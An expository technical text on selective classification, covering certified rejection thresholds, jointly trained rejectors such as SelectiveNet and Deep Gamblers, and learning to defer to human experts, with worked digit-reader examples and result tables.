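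The score in these experiments was the softmax response. Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why it works. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, counting only the network's first guess, the softmax response had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while Monte Carlo dropout's was above 20%. The softmax response remains the standard baseline, and *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) notes that it can be a strong score even for networks trained together with a rejector.

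Changing the score can reverse the order in which answers are accepted without changing any answer, as entropy did for the two smudges earlier. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) shows that the gap between the top two probabilities can do the same, so for a real network the engineer has to check which score ranks the answers better. A certificate is valid with either score, but a poor score reduces coverage.

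### Scanning from the strict end

Engineers who test thresholds in a fixed order don't have to divide δ among them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a scan that starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The scan can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if it passes the first such threshold, which happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds follow.

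Stopping at the first failure is essential because selective risk does not always rise as the threshold loosens. A looser threshold may let in a run of correct answers and pass after a stricter one has failed. An engineer who continues past failures and takes the loosest threshold that passes is again selecting from many tests a result that may have passed by chance.

The strictest thresholds accept the fewest answers. Even a reader that makes no errors needs 299 accepted answers to certify a 1% error rate at 95% confidence, so a scan that starts at a threshold with only 50 accepted answers stops immediately. *Learn then Test* (2021) leaves out thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted answers. *I-CALM* (2026), which applies the scan to language models, starts from several points and divides δ among them.

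The amount of data needed depends heavily on how far the system's true error rate is below the target. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many accepted answers give an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10%. A system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179. If a hospital wants a separate certificate for each of 50 patient groups, each group needs 450 at that rate, and 13,407 if the true rate is 9%.

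### Certificates for language models

A language model's answer is free text, so the rejector may have no list of class probabilities to compare. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses semantic entropy instead. It samples ten answers to each question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. The paper's method, confidence-interval calibration, marks the model's answers to held-out questions as right or wrong, computes an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, and keeps the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target.

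They tested seven older open models on two sets of questions, dividing each set at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are results for five of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with a 5% target and the exact binomial bound:

| Model | Error rate if it always answers | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Splits with no certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
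| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 4.3% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 86 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | – | – | 100 |

The method works for the first three models. Most of the lost coverage reflects how often the model is wrong and how well semantic entropy identifies its errors. The choice of bound also affects coverage. Dong and Shinnou tried the simpler Hoeffding bound, which adds a margin that depends only on the number of accepted answers. For 12 errors in 1,000 answers, it gives an upper limit of 5.1% on the error rate, compared with 1.9% from the exact bound. On TriviaQA, a test with free-form answers, the Hoeffding bound certified no threshold at the 5% target for Qwen2.5-14B in any of the 100 splits. The exact bound certified one in every split, with 62% of questions answered and 4.0% of those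 answers wrong.

Vicuna-13B's average of 5.5% is above the target. This does not by itself contradict the theorem, which limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold over all splits, including those that return none. When only 14 splits in 100 return a threshold, they tend to be the ones whose calibration halves had low error by chance. But the theorem does not cover the experiments as Dong and Shinnou ran them, because it requires dividing δ by the number of thresholds and they used the full δ. They argued that selective risk is nearly monotonic and that a fixed-order scan needs no division, but such a scan must stop at the first failure, and their pseudocode does not. The good results for the stronger models are evidence that using the full δ often does little harm, but they do not guarantee the error rate.

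The shortcut of choosing the loosest threshold that passes can break even a weaker guarantee, which requires the error rate to meet the target only on average over calibration sets. Under this guarantee, a cautious threshold from one set can offset a bad one from another. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which the shortcut fails. Its corrected method starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and loosens it by a limited number of cases.

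### When future cases differ

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose the digit reader misreads 1% of the digits it accepts from dry envelopes and 6% of those it accepts from wet ones. If 5% of the accepted digits in the held-out set come from wet envelopes, the error rate on that set is about 1.25%. In a rainy week, when 40% of the accepted digits come from wet envelopes, the error rate is 3%. A guarantee of at most 1.9% then fails, even though the threshold and the reader's accuracy on each kind of envelope are unchanged.

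Zhou and Wang measured this effect by calibrating on some groups of simulated cases and testing on others. They allowed the error rate at a certified threshold to exceed its target in up to 10% of trials. It did so in at most 1% of trials when calibration and test cases came from the same mixture, but in 9% to 30% when the test cases came from new groups. In a test on AI-generated images with a 20% target, the result depended almost entirely on which image generators were missing from the calibration data. The exact bound failed in every run that left out all three of the hardest generators, and in none that left out at most one.

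Zhou and Wang also tried computing a threshold for each known group and using the strictest. In the simulation with a 10% target, this cut failures from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. This method still gives no guarantee for unseen groups.

### What the threshold learns

Geifman and El-Yaniv call the ability to know what you don't know "a rudimentary kind of self-awareness". Their rejector has one advantage over Chow's, which is that its threshold depends on the predictor's actual mistakes on held-out data. If the predictor's probabilities are too extreme, the engineer can see this in the held-out errors and raises the threshold.

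But certification changes only the threshold. In a search over 1,100 cases, the marks of right and wrong affect the machine only through 11 pass-or-fail results, which together select one number. If most of the errors are wet 4s, the machine cannot learn to reject wet 4s in particular and can only require more confidence for every digit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats learning a better score, calibrating that score and applying a threshold as separate operations, and certification does not include the first. An engineer could use the same marks to train an evaluator that supplies the score, but the certificate does not require it.

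Calibrating the threshold also gives the rejector no new information. The softmax response is still one number from the predictor's output. Semantic entropy measures the spread of the model's own answers, which carries information about the model, but nobody trained the measure to recognise errors. In both cases, only the rejector uses the result. The certified 1.9% is recorded only in the engineer's records, not in the system. If someone retrains the predictor and forgets to recalibrate, the rejector will keep applying the old threshold.

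## Rejectors trained together with the classifier

Certifying a threshold does not change the predictor. A digit classifier, for example, was still trained to answer every digit, including the blotted ones that a clerk will end up reading, and the threshold can only withhold answers that the classifier scores low. Since about 2006, researchers have tried to build the cost of rejection into training. They first kept the threshold and later replaced it with a second learned function.

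### Putting the cost of rejection into the loss

In 2006 the statisticians Herbei and Wegkamp analysed two ways to learn a classifier with a reject option. The first estimates the posterior probabilities and applies Chow's rule to the estimates. How well it works depends on how accurate the estimates are and how many cases lie close to a threshold, where a small error can change the decision. The second searches a set of candidate classifiers for the one with the lowest total loss on the training examples, counting 1 for an error and *t* for a rejection. This method is attractive in theory, but the search is often impractical because the loss changes in jumps. A small adjustment to the classifier usually leaves the loss unchanged, which gives no indication of how to reduce it.

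Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, replaced this cost with a surrogate loss, a stand-in that a computer can minimise efficiently. Their classifier handles two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and outputs one number *f*(*x*). The sign of *f* gives the class, and the machine rejects when *f* is close to zero. With *z* = *y f*(*x*), which is positive for a right answer, the loss is

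- 1 − *az* if *z* is below 0, where *a* = (1 − *t*)/*t*
- 1 − *z* if *z* is between 0 and 1
- 0 if *z* is 1 or more

In the ordinary hinge loss, used to train support vector machines, *a* is 1. Here a rejection cost of 0.2 gives *a* = 4, so the loss rises four times as steeply once the answer is wrong.

That slope reproduces Chow's rule. Let η be the posterior probability of class +1. The expected loss is piecewise linear in *f*, with corners at *f* = −1, 0 and +1, so its minimum is at a corner. Its values at the corners are η/*t*, 1 and (1 − η)/*t*. Multiplying these by *t* gives η, *t* and 1 − η, which are Chow's expected losses for answering −1, rejecting, and answering +1. The loss is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum.

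But the ideal output takes only three values, so the probability is lost. As *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019) points out, a hospital that revises its rejection cost therefore has to retrain the classifier. With a smooth loss, it could keep the classifier and change only the threshold. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) introduces a related loss that estimates probabilities only near Chow's two thresholds, since precision elsewhere does not affect any decision. In all these designs, the rejector is a threshold on the predictor's output.

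### A second function for rejecting

*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) made the rejector a separate function from the predictor. The sign of the predictor *h*(*x*) gives the label, and the rejector *r* withholds it when *r*(*x*) is zero or less. Training chooses *h* and *r* together, each from its own set of candidate functions, to minimize the expected loss, which again counts 1 for an accepted error and *t* for a rejection.

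They argued for this with a one-dimensional example. Suppose a machine uses a scale to label parcels as light or heavy, where heavy means over 5 kg. The readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10 kg. Readings of 2 kg and above are reliable, but the scale sometimes sticks, so half of the parcels with readings below 2 kg are really heavy. The predictor can only be a single cut-off on the reading, and the best one is 5 kg. It mislabels 10% of all parcels, all with readings below 2 kg.

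A confidence threshold for this predictor rejects readings within some distance of 5 kg, but the predictor gets those readings right. Rejecting a reading of 0 requires a band 5 kg wide on each side, which makes the machine reject everything. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the best threshold rejects nothing and gives an average cost of 0.10. A separate rejector that rejects readings below 2 kg lowers the average cost to 0.04.

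The threshold fails here because the predictor is too simple. The true posterior for a reading of 1 kg is 0.5, so Chow's rule would reject it, but the reading's distance from the cut-off does not reflect that. A more flexible predictor could learn the posterior and would not need the second function.

The example also supports using a separate rejector but not training it jointly, since an engineer could find the 5 kg cut-off first and fit *r* afterwards. Joint training helps in a harder version, where readings below 4 kg are unreliable and 70% of the parcels with those readings are heavy. A predictor that has to answer every case does best by calling every parcel heavy, which is wrong 22% of the time, compared with 28% for the 5 kg cut-off. A rejector added to that predictor should refuse everything below 5 kg, which gives an average loss of 0.10. Trained together, the predictor can learn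 the 5 kg cut-off and the rejector can learn to refuse only readings below 4 kg, which reduces the average loss to 0.08.

*When No-Rejection Learning Is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) states that this advantage disappears if the candidates include the best possible classifier. Engineers can then train the predictor without considering rejection. The best possible classifier gives the most probable label for every input, so it is also the best one on whatever subset the rejector accepts. In the harder parcel problem, that classifier labels parcels heavy below 4 kg, light from 4 to 5 kg and heavy above 5 kg, which no single cut-off can do.

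Minimising the two-function cost directly is as hard as before, so Cortes and colleagues derived surrogates for it. The main one is

max{ 1 + ½(*r*(*x*) − *y h*(*x*)), *t*(1 − β*r*(*x*)), 0 }, with β = 1/(1 − 2*t*)

The first term grows when the machine accepts a case that *h* gets wrong, and the second grows when it rejects. With this value of β, the minimiser agrees with Chow's rule if *h* and *r* can be any functions.

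They compared the method with a threshold classifier trained on Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss, using seven small public data sets and a rejection cost of 0.25. They then moved the threshold so that both systems rejected the same share of cases. These are the results for five of the sets:

| Data set | Cases rejected | Error rate with a threshold | Error rate with a separate rejector |
|---|---|---|---|
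| Cod | 2.4% | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| Skin | 5.2% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| Banknote | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Haberman | 43.9% | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Pima | 70.0% | 11.2% | 4.3% |

The other two datasets provide little evidence. On the liver data, the new method rejected 98% of cases and had an average loss of 0.248, when rejecting every case would have given a loss of 0.25. On the Australian data, the threshold classifier's error rate reportedly rose from 8.1% to 34.9% when its rejections went up from 13.6% to 17.2%. This is hard to believe, because a stricter threshold can only remove errors. The remaining gains are large, but the predictors were kernel machines, which are fairly simple models, and simple predictors are the ones that a separate rejector should help in theory.

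### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) brought joint training to deep networks with *SelectiveNet*. They motivated it with the example of two students facing an exam on ten topics, in which each may choose five questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. Similarly, a network should do better if it is trained for the share of cases it will have to answer.

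SelectiveNet has a shared body, which turns an image into a list of internal activations, and three output heads that take this list as input. The prediction head *f* gives the class probabilities. The selection head *g* is a small network with a single output between 0 and 1, and the system answers if that output is above a threshold. The auxiliary head *h* also predicts the class, but only during training.

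The designer chooses a target coverage *c*. Training then minimises

½ [ *R* + λ max(0, *c* − φ)² ] + ½ *L*ₕ

Here φ is the average value of *g* over the training images, and *R* is the prediction head's average loss with each image weighted by *g*. The squared term penalises coverage below the target, with λ set to 32. *L*ₕ is the auxiliary head's ordinary loss on all the images.

Suppose a batch holds three clean digits, each with a loss of 0.01, and the wet 4, with a loss of 0.60. If *g* is 1 for all four, *R* is 0.16. If *g* drops to 0 for the wet 4, *R* falls to 0.01. With a target coverage of 75%, there is no penalty, so rejecting the wet 4 lowers the overall loss. With a target of 100%, coverage is 25 points short and the penalty is 32 × 0.25² = 2, which far exceeds the 0.15 reduction in *R*.

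The auxiliary head's loss trains the body of the network on every image, including those that *g* rejects, so an early mistake in selection doesn't become permanent. Without it, the network would concentrate on a fraction *c* of the images before it had learned useful features, and would overfit to the wrong ones.

The penalty controls coverage only approximately. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of the test images. A softmax-response threshold chosen to accept 75% of the training images accepted only 64% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on *g* using a separate set of images, which need no labels because coverage depends only on how many images are accepted.

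One result goes against the exam analogy. Networks were trained for five different coverages, and each was then recalibrated to all five. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 80% had an error rate of 0.86%, while the one trained for 90% had 0.79%. At 90% coverage, these two networks did equally well. Differences appeared mainly when the training and target coverages were further apart. At 70% coverage, for example, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the one trained for 70%. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between the three training runs.

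The selection head is more clearly useful in regression, where there are no class probabilities to threshold. SelectiveNet was used to predict the compressive strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, on a dataset of 1,030 samples. At coverages from 50% to 80%, its mean squared error was 7% to 17% lower than Monte Carlo dropout's, which also needed 200 passes through the network for each prediction.

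### Abstaining as an extra class

Cortes and colleagues had decided against treating "reject" as an extra class, because no training example carries that label. *Deep Gamblers* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a loss that trains a reject output without the label. A digit classifier trained this way has eleven outputs that sum to one. The first ten represent bets on a horse race, one on each digit, and the eleventh represents money the gambler keeps. A winning bet pays *o* times the stake, so the gambler ends the race with *o b*ᵧ + *b*₀, where *b*ᵧ is the stake on the true digit and *b*₀ is the money kept. Training maximises the average logarithm of this sum. The gambler does best to bet everything if *o* is above the number of classes, and to keep everything if *o* is below 1.

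If the posteriors are known, the best bets can be worked out by hand. With a payoff of 2.2, which gave the best single network on CIFAR-10, the gambler keeps 2% of the money for the clean 7, whose posterior is 0.99. The gambler keeps 73% for a smudge with 0.60 on 4 and 0.05 on each of eight other digits, but nothing for a smudge with 0.55 on 4 and 0.45 on 9, because half the money on each digit returns 1.1 times the stake whichever one wins. The eleventh output would therefore rank this last smudge as the safest of the three, although its answer is the most likely to be wrong.

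A trained network only approximates these bets. Ziyin and colleagues thought that the loss led the network to a better internal representation, with the classes further apart, and they did not regard the rejection score as the core of the method. They also found that low payoffs could make the network abstain on every input. On CIFAR-10 they avoided this by training with the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data.

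The next table compares the error rates of the two designs with those of a softmax threshold on a standard network. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Ziyin and colleagues copied the setup of the SelectiveNet experiments and took the results for the other two methods from those experiments.

| Test set | Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
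| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| | 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| | 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| | 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |
| SVHN | 100% | 3.21% | 3.21% | 3.24% |
| | 90% | 0.89% | 0.82% | 0.76% |
| | 80% | 0.61% | 0.53% | 0.51% |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 100% | 3.58% | 3.58% | 2.93% |
| | 90% | 1.10% | 0.93% | 0.59% |
| | 80% | 0.68% | 0.35% | 0.46% |

Both designs beat the softmax threshold in almost every comparison, though the error counts are small. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet made about 69 errors in 8,000 answers, and the softmax threshold made about 84.

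### Where the gains came from

Each column of that table comes from a different network as well as a different rejector, so the table cannot show which of the two caused the differences in error. On CIFAR-10 and Cats vs. Dogs, the Deep Gamblers network already made fewer errors at full coverage, and Ziyin and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison harder to interpret. On SVHN, it made slightly more errors at full coverage but fewer at 90% coverage, so it must have ranked those images better. This does not establish that the eleventh output was responsible, because the same network's softmax response might also have ranked them better.

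In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, first posted in 2022, Feng and colleagues trained networks with the new losses, ignored the selection head or abstain output, and thresholded the class probabilities instead. They reported that selecting by class probability worked better than the purpose-built mechanisms, by a significant margin, at every coverage and on every data set they tried. They argued that the new losses had produced a better classifier and that the parts added for rejection were unnecessary. They also added a term to the loss, based on the entropy of the class probabilities, which improved selection further.

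Other researchers took up the idea quickly. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes, as a separate method, a network trained with SelectiveNet's loss and this entropy term that uses softmax response for selection. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* starts from the same finding but tries to improve the selection head by guiding its training with the softmax response, the score the head was meant to replace. The resulting selection head outperformed the original SelectiveNet's at all coverages, most clearly at low ones.

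Replacing the abstain output with softmax selection may not help on every dataset. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) compared its own method with Deep Gamblers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The new method was significantly better than Deep Gamblers with the original abstain output at 11 of 14 coverages, and with softmax selection at 13 of 14. Counts of significant differences are a crude measure, but these don't suggest that dropping the abstain output helped on CelebA.

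*Selective Classification under Distribution Shifts* criticises softmax-based selection, including that of Feng and colleagues, because it is sensitive to the scale of the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Suppose one image's top logit leads a single rival by 1, with the other classes far behind, and another image's top logit leads nine rivals by 1.5 each. The top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.33. If every logit were five times larger, the predicted classes would stay the same, but the probabilities would be 0.993 and 0.995, so the second image would now have the higher one. The paper proposes measuring the margin between the raw logits instead.

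More recent work makes it look even harder to tell what causes an improvement. Rabanser and Papernot, whose analysis of the gap between real and ideal rejection was discussed alongside Chow's rule, add two sources of that gap to those already described: chance variation in finite samples, and flaws in implementation or shifts in the data. They also warn that the sources interact. A larger network often both fits the task better and ranks its answers better, so nobody can attribute the improvement to one or the other. A new loss could easily do the same. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers nevertheless remain standard points of comparison. *CHASE* (2026) uses both, rebuilt on a common type of network with identical inputs to reduce the effect of differences between the networks.

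### A judge of the predictor or a picker of easy inputs

Engineers train the selection head, like the separate rejector of Cortes and colleagues, with a signal from the predictor's performance on each case. In SelectiveNet, the combined loss determines what that signal is. Closing the gate slightly on a training image lowers the total if the prediction head's loss on that image is greater than

*R* + 2λφ(*c* − φ)

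where the second part applies only while coverage is below the target. With a target of 80% and coverage at 79%, that part is 2 × 32 × 0.79 × 0.01, or about 0.51. If *R* is 0.05, the gate starts to close on the wet 4, whose loss is 0.60, and to open on any digit with a loss below 0.56. So the head learns from how badly this particular predictor does, image by image. In that respect it resembles an evaluator.

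The head can succeed without representing anything about the predictor. Like Machine B's small network, it may learn only that blots go with errors. It also learns from the same images the predictor is training on. A network that has nearly memorised those images makes few errors on them, which leaves the head few failures to learn from. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) describes the alternative used for Machine B, a rejector trained on the marked answers of a finished predictor. Those marks apply only to that predictor, and collecting them for another is expensive.

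In joint training, unlike with a separately trained rejector, *g* also weights the prediction head's loss, so rejecting an image stops the prediction head from learning from it. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the activations of SelectiveNet's body and found that rejected images of aeroplanes, ships and birds were mixed together, whereas a standard network kept the classes fairly well apart even among images it would reject. They suggest that SelectiveNet reserves its capacity for the images it will answer. Some images may therefore be hard for this predictor because the selection head rejected them during training. In use, the selection head's output only determines whether the system answers.

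The abstain output of Deep Gamblers is less clearly an evaluator. At its optimum, it is a function of the class posteriors, like the rejection channel in Chow's machine. The rejector of Cortes and colleagues learns from the predictor's errors during training, but once trained it takes only the input. In the parcel example, it learns that the scale sticks below 2 kg, which is a fact about the scale rather than the predictor.

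SelectiveNet's selection head receives no input from the prediction head, so its output cannot reflect changes made to the prediction head after training. If an engineer replaced the weights in the prediction head's last layer with random numbers, the class probabilities would change and most answers would become wrong. The selection head's output would stay the same for every image, so it would still accept clean digits at the same rate.

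## Learning to defer to an expert

The loss functions in the previous section assign the same loss to every rejection. That is reasonable if the clerk never makes a mistake, or makes mistakes equally often on every digit. In the earlier table of 1,000 digits, the machine withheld 100, of which it would have misread 41. If the clerk reads all 100 correctly, the machine and the clerk together make 9 errors. If the clerk misreads 20, the total is 29. If the clerk misreads 50, the total is 59, which is more than the 50 errors the machine would have made without a clerk.

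Some engineers still assume a perfect reviewer, as Muric and Minton (2026) do in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* for a two-class system whose reviewer has time for only some of the cases. Reviewing a case with probability *p* of being positive then prevents min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors on average, so the reviewer should get the cases with *p* closest to 0.5. If the reviewer can make mistakes, the least certain cases may not be the best ones to send.

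Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that looks for melanoma. The program is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so a reject option would pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. In their alternative, which they called "learning to defer", the training objective adds the program's loss on the cases it keeps to the expert's loss on the cases it hands over. If the expert's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to the ordinary objective with a fixed penalty for each rejection.

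Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. The expert was a second neural network with some extra information, and they reversed 30% of its answers for defendants below the average age. This made the expert less accurate overall than the program. The best deferring systems still beat both, because they deferred more often on the older defendants. A version that only put thresholds on the program's output could not adapt this way, so they gave the deferral function the defendant's record as well.

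### The optimal rule

If all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer when the expert's chance of being right on an input exceeds the posterior probability of the most likely class. Otherwise, the machine should predict that class.

Suppose the digit reader's highest posterior for one smudge is 0.70, and the clerk reads similar smudges correctly 65% of the time. The machine should keep this case, because its chance of error is 30% and the clerk's is 35%. For another mark, the highest posterior is 0.90, and the clerk reads marks like it correctly 97% of the time. The machine should defer this case, even though it would probably read the digit correctly, because deferring cuts the chance of error from 10% to 3%. No threshold on the machine's confidence produces both decisions, since any threshold that rejects the second mark also rejects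 the first. The digits sent to the clerk are therefore not necessarily the ones for which the machine's confidence was lowest.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that Chow's rule is a special case of learning to defer. Its threshold of 1 − *t* corresponds to the accuracy of an expert whose accuracy is known and the same on every input. The digit reader's threshold of 0.9 would be right for a clerk who costs nothing and reads 90% of digits correctly, however badly the ink has run.

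The clerk can outperform even a machine with the true posteriors, because those posteriors depend only on the image of one digit, while the clerk can also read the name of the town on the envelope.

### Training one network to answer and defer

To apply the rule directly, an engineer would need the true posteriors and the expert's true accuracy on every input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn the decision from examples. Each training example consists of an input *x*, its correct label *y* and the expert's answer *m*. The predictor *h* and rejector *r* are the two functions of the previous section, with *r*(*x*) = 1 now meaning "defer". The system loss is

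*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if not. The system therefore loses 1 whenever whoever answers is wrong. Like the earlier losses that count errors, this one is hard to minimise directly.

Mozannar and Sontag first treated "defer" as an additional output and gave every output a cost. For a 4, the output "4" costs 0, each of the other nine digits costs 1, and "defer" costs 0 if the clerk read the digit correctly and 1 if the clerk misread it. Choosing the output with the lowest expected cost is a standard problem called cost-sensitive learning.

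Their second step was a surrogate loss for that problem. It takes the negative logarithm of each output's softmax probability, weighted by how far that output's cost lies below the highest cost. With the costs above, only two terms remain:

−log *p*ᵧ − 1{*m* = *y*} log *p*⊥

Here *p*ᵧ is the network's probability for the correct digit and *p*⊥ its probability for "defer". The eleven probabilities sum to one. Suppose the network gives the wet 4 a probability of 0.5 for "4", 0.4 for "9" and 0.1 for "defer". If the clerk misread it, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and training raises only the probability of "4". If the clerk read it correctly, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.1, or about 3.0, and training mainly raises the probability of "defer".

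A surrogate loss is consistent if the functions that minimise it, out of all possible functions, also minimise the original loss. To see that this one is, let η*ₖ* be the posterior probability of class *k* and *q* the expert's chance of being right, both for a given input. The expected surrogate loss is −Σ η*ₖ* log *pₖ* − *q* log *p*⊥. The weights add up to 1 + *q*, and the best probabilities are proportional to them:

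*pₖ* = η*ₖ* / (1 + *q*) and *p*⊥ = *q* / (1 + *q*)

"Defer" is therefore the largest output exactly when *q* exceeds every η*ₖ*, which is the optimal rule. For the mark, where the largest η*ₖ* is 0.90 and *q* is 0.97, the output is 0.457 for the top digit and 0.492 for "defer". For the smudge, where the largest η*ₖ* is 0.70 and *q* is 0.65, the output is 0.424 for the top digit and 0.394 for "defer".

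Consistency guarantees less for simple models, which cannot represent every function. Mozannar and Sontag simulated data with two groups, one of which the expert could classify well, and allowed only linear classifiers. A linear classifier can't fit both groups, so it should focus on the one the expert classifies poorly. Over 200 trials, their method with a modified loss, which drops the first term whenever the expert is right, was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a method that trained the classifier without considering the expert. With the consistent loss, their method did no better than the comparison method.

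### How much joint training gained

The main comparison method in their experiments trains two models separately. One classifies, and the other estimates whether the expert will be right. The system defers if the second model's confidence in the expert is higher than the first model's confidence in its own prediction. This method is also consistent, so joint training can have an advantage only when the data or the models are limited.

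On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts who were always right on the first *k* of the ten categories and guessed on the rest. Joint training raised the accuracy of the whole system by about one point on average. The advantage was much larger with little data. With 2,000 training images and an expert on five categories, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag also adapted the objective of Madras and colleagues to several classes, but the system trained with it learned never to defer. The network's loss on its training images fell to zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the objective always favored answering.

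Another experiment used real human labels for CIFAR-10 images, about fifty per image. The simulated expert drew one of these labels at random and was right 95.2% of the time. Only 5,000 images with human labels were available for training, so Mozannar and Sontag tried two methods. In one, they trained a model on those images to predict where the expert would err on the other 50,000. In the other, they trained the network on the 50,000 first and then trained it to defer.

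| Method | Accuracy of the whole system | Coverage | Accuracy on the images the network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss, expert's errors guessed | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Joint loss, deferral taught afterwards | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Two separate models | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The separate models did no better than the human alone, though they left only a fifth of the images to the human. Joint training did about a point better but left nearly half to the human. An employer who pays for each label would want to compare the methods at equal coverage. Mozannar and Sontag did this on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who was always right when the image showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. At every coverage, joint training ranked patients better than either the separate models or a simple confidence threshold. When the simulated radiologist was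 equally accurate on all images, estimating the expert's accuracy separately gave no advantage over the simple threshold, as the optimal rule predicts.

The gain was small, 92.9% against 92.4%, on a set of tweets that the system had to check for hate speech and offensive language. This experiment also showed that a combined system can be more biased than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.23 for the classifier, 0.03 for one simulated expert, and 0.45 for the two combined by separate confidences.

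### Estimating the expert's accuracy

To decide whether to defer, a machine only needs to estimate which is more likely to be right, itself or the expert. A hospital may also want the probabilities themselves, so that it knows how far to trust the doctor's answer. Rearranging the formula for *p*⊥ gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, *q* = *p*⊥/(1 − *p*⊥). *p*⊥ should never exceed 0.5, its value for a perfect expert, but a softmax output can be anything up to 1. An output of 0.55 gives an estimated accuracy of 122%.

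In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained Mozannar and Sontag's system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on half of the categories and guessed on the others. The system's estimate of the probability that the expert was right exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Capping these estimates at 100% still left an average gap of 7.6 percentage points between the expert's estimated and observed accuracy.

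They replace the single softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers. In a digit reader, ten classifiers would each estimate the probability that the mark is a particular digit, and an eleventh would estimate the probability that the clerk will read it correctly. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so no estimate can exceed 100%. This one-vs-all loss is also consistent. It reduced the average gap to 3.0 points, and the system's accuracy was similar or better on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. One drawback is that the digit probabilities no longer add up to one.

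Cao and colleagues disputed the diagnosis by proving that the problem affects every loss of this type that treats "defer" as interchangeable with the classes, whether or not it uses softmax. A mark can be only one digit, so the digit probabilities must sum to one, but the clerk's chance of reading the mark correctly is not part of that sum. Their own loss keeps softmax for the classes and estimates the expert's accuracy with a separate bounded function.

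### Several experts, and experts who change

If there are several clerks, the machine should defer to the one most likely to be right on this digit, provided that clerk is more likely to be right than the machine. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended both losses to this case and found a further problem with the softmax version. Each clerk's chance of being right is estimated as that clerk's output divided by 1 minus the sum of all the clerks' outputs, so an error in one output affects every clerk's estimate. Suppose two clerks have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, so their ideal outputs are 0.36 and 0.24. If the network overstates the first output as 0.46, the estimate for the second clerk rises from 0.6 to 0.8, even with the second output unchanged. One-vs-all estimates do not affect each other like this, although Verma and colleagues report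 trade-offs between the two versions in practice.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, prove stronger guarantees for a broad family of such losses. Unlike plain consistency guarantees, their bounds apply to a restricted set of functions, such as linear models, and to training that stops short of the optimum.

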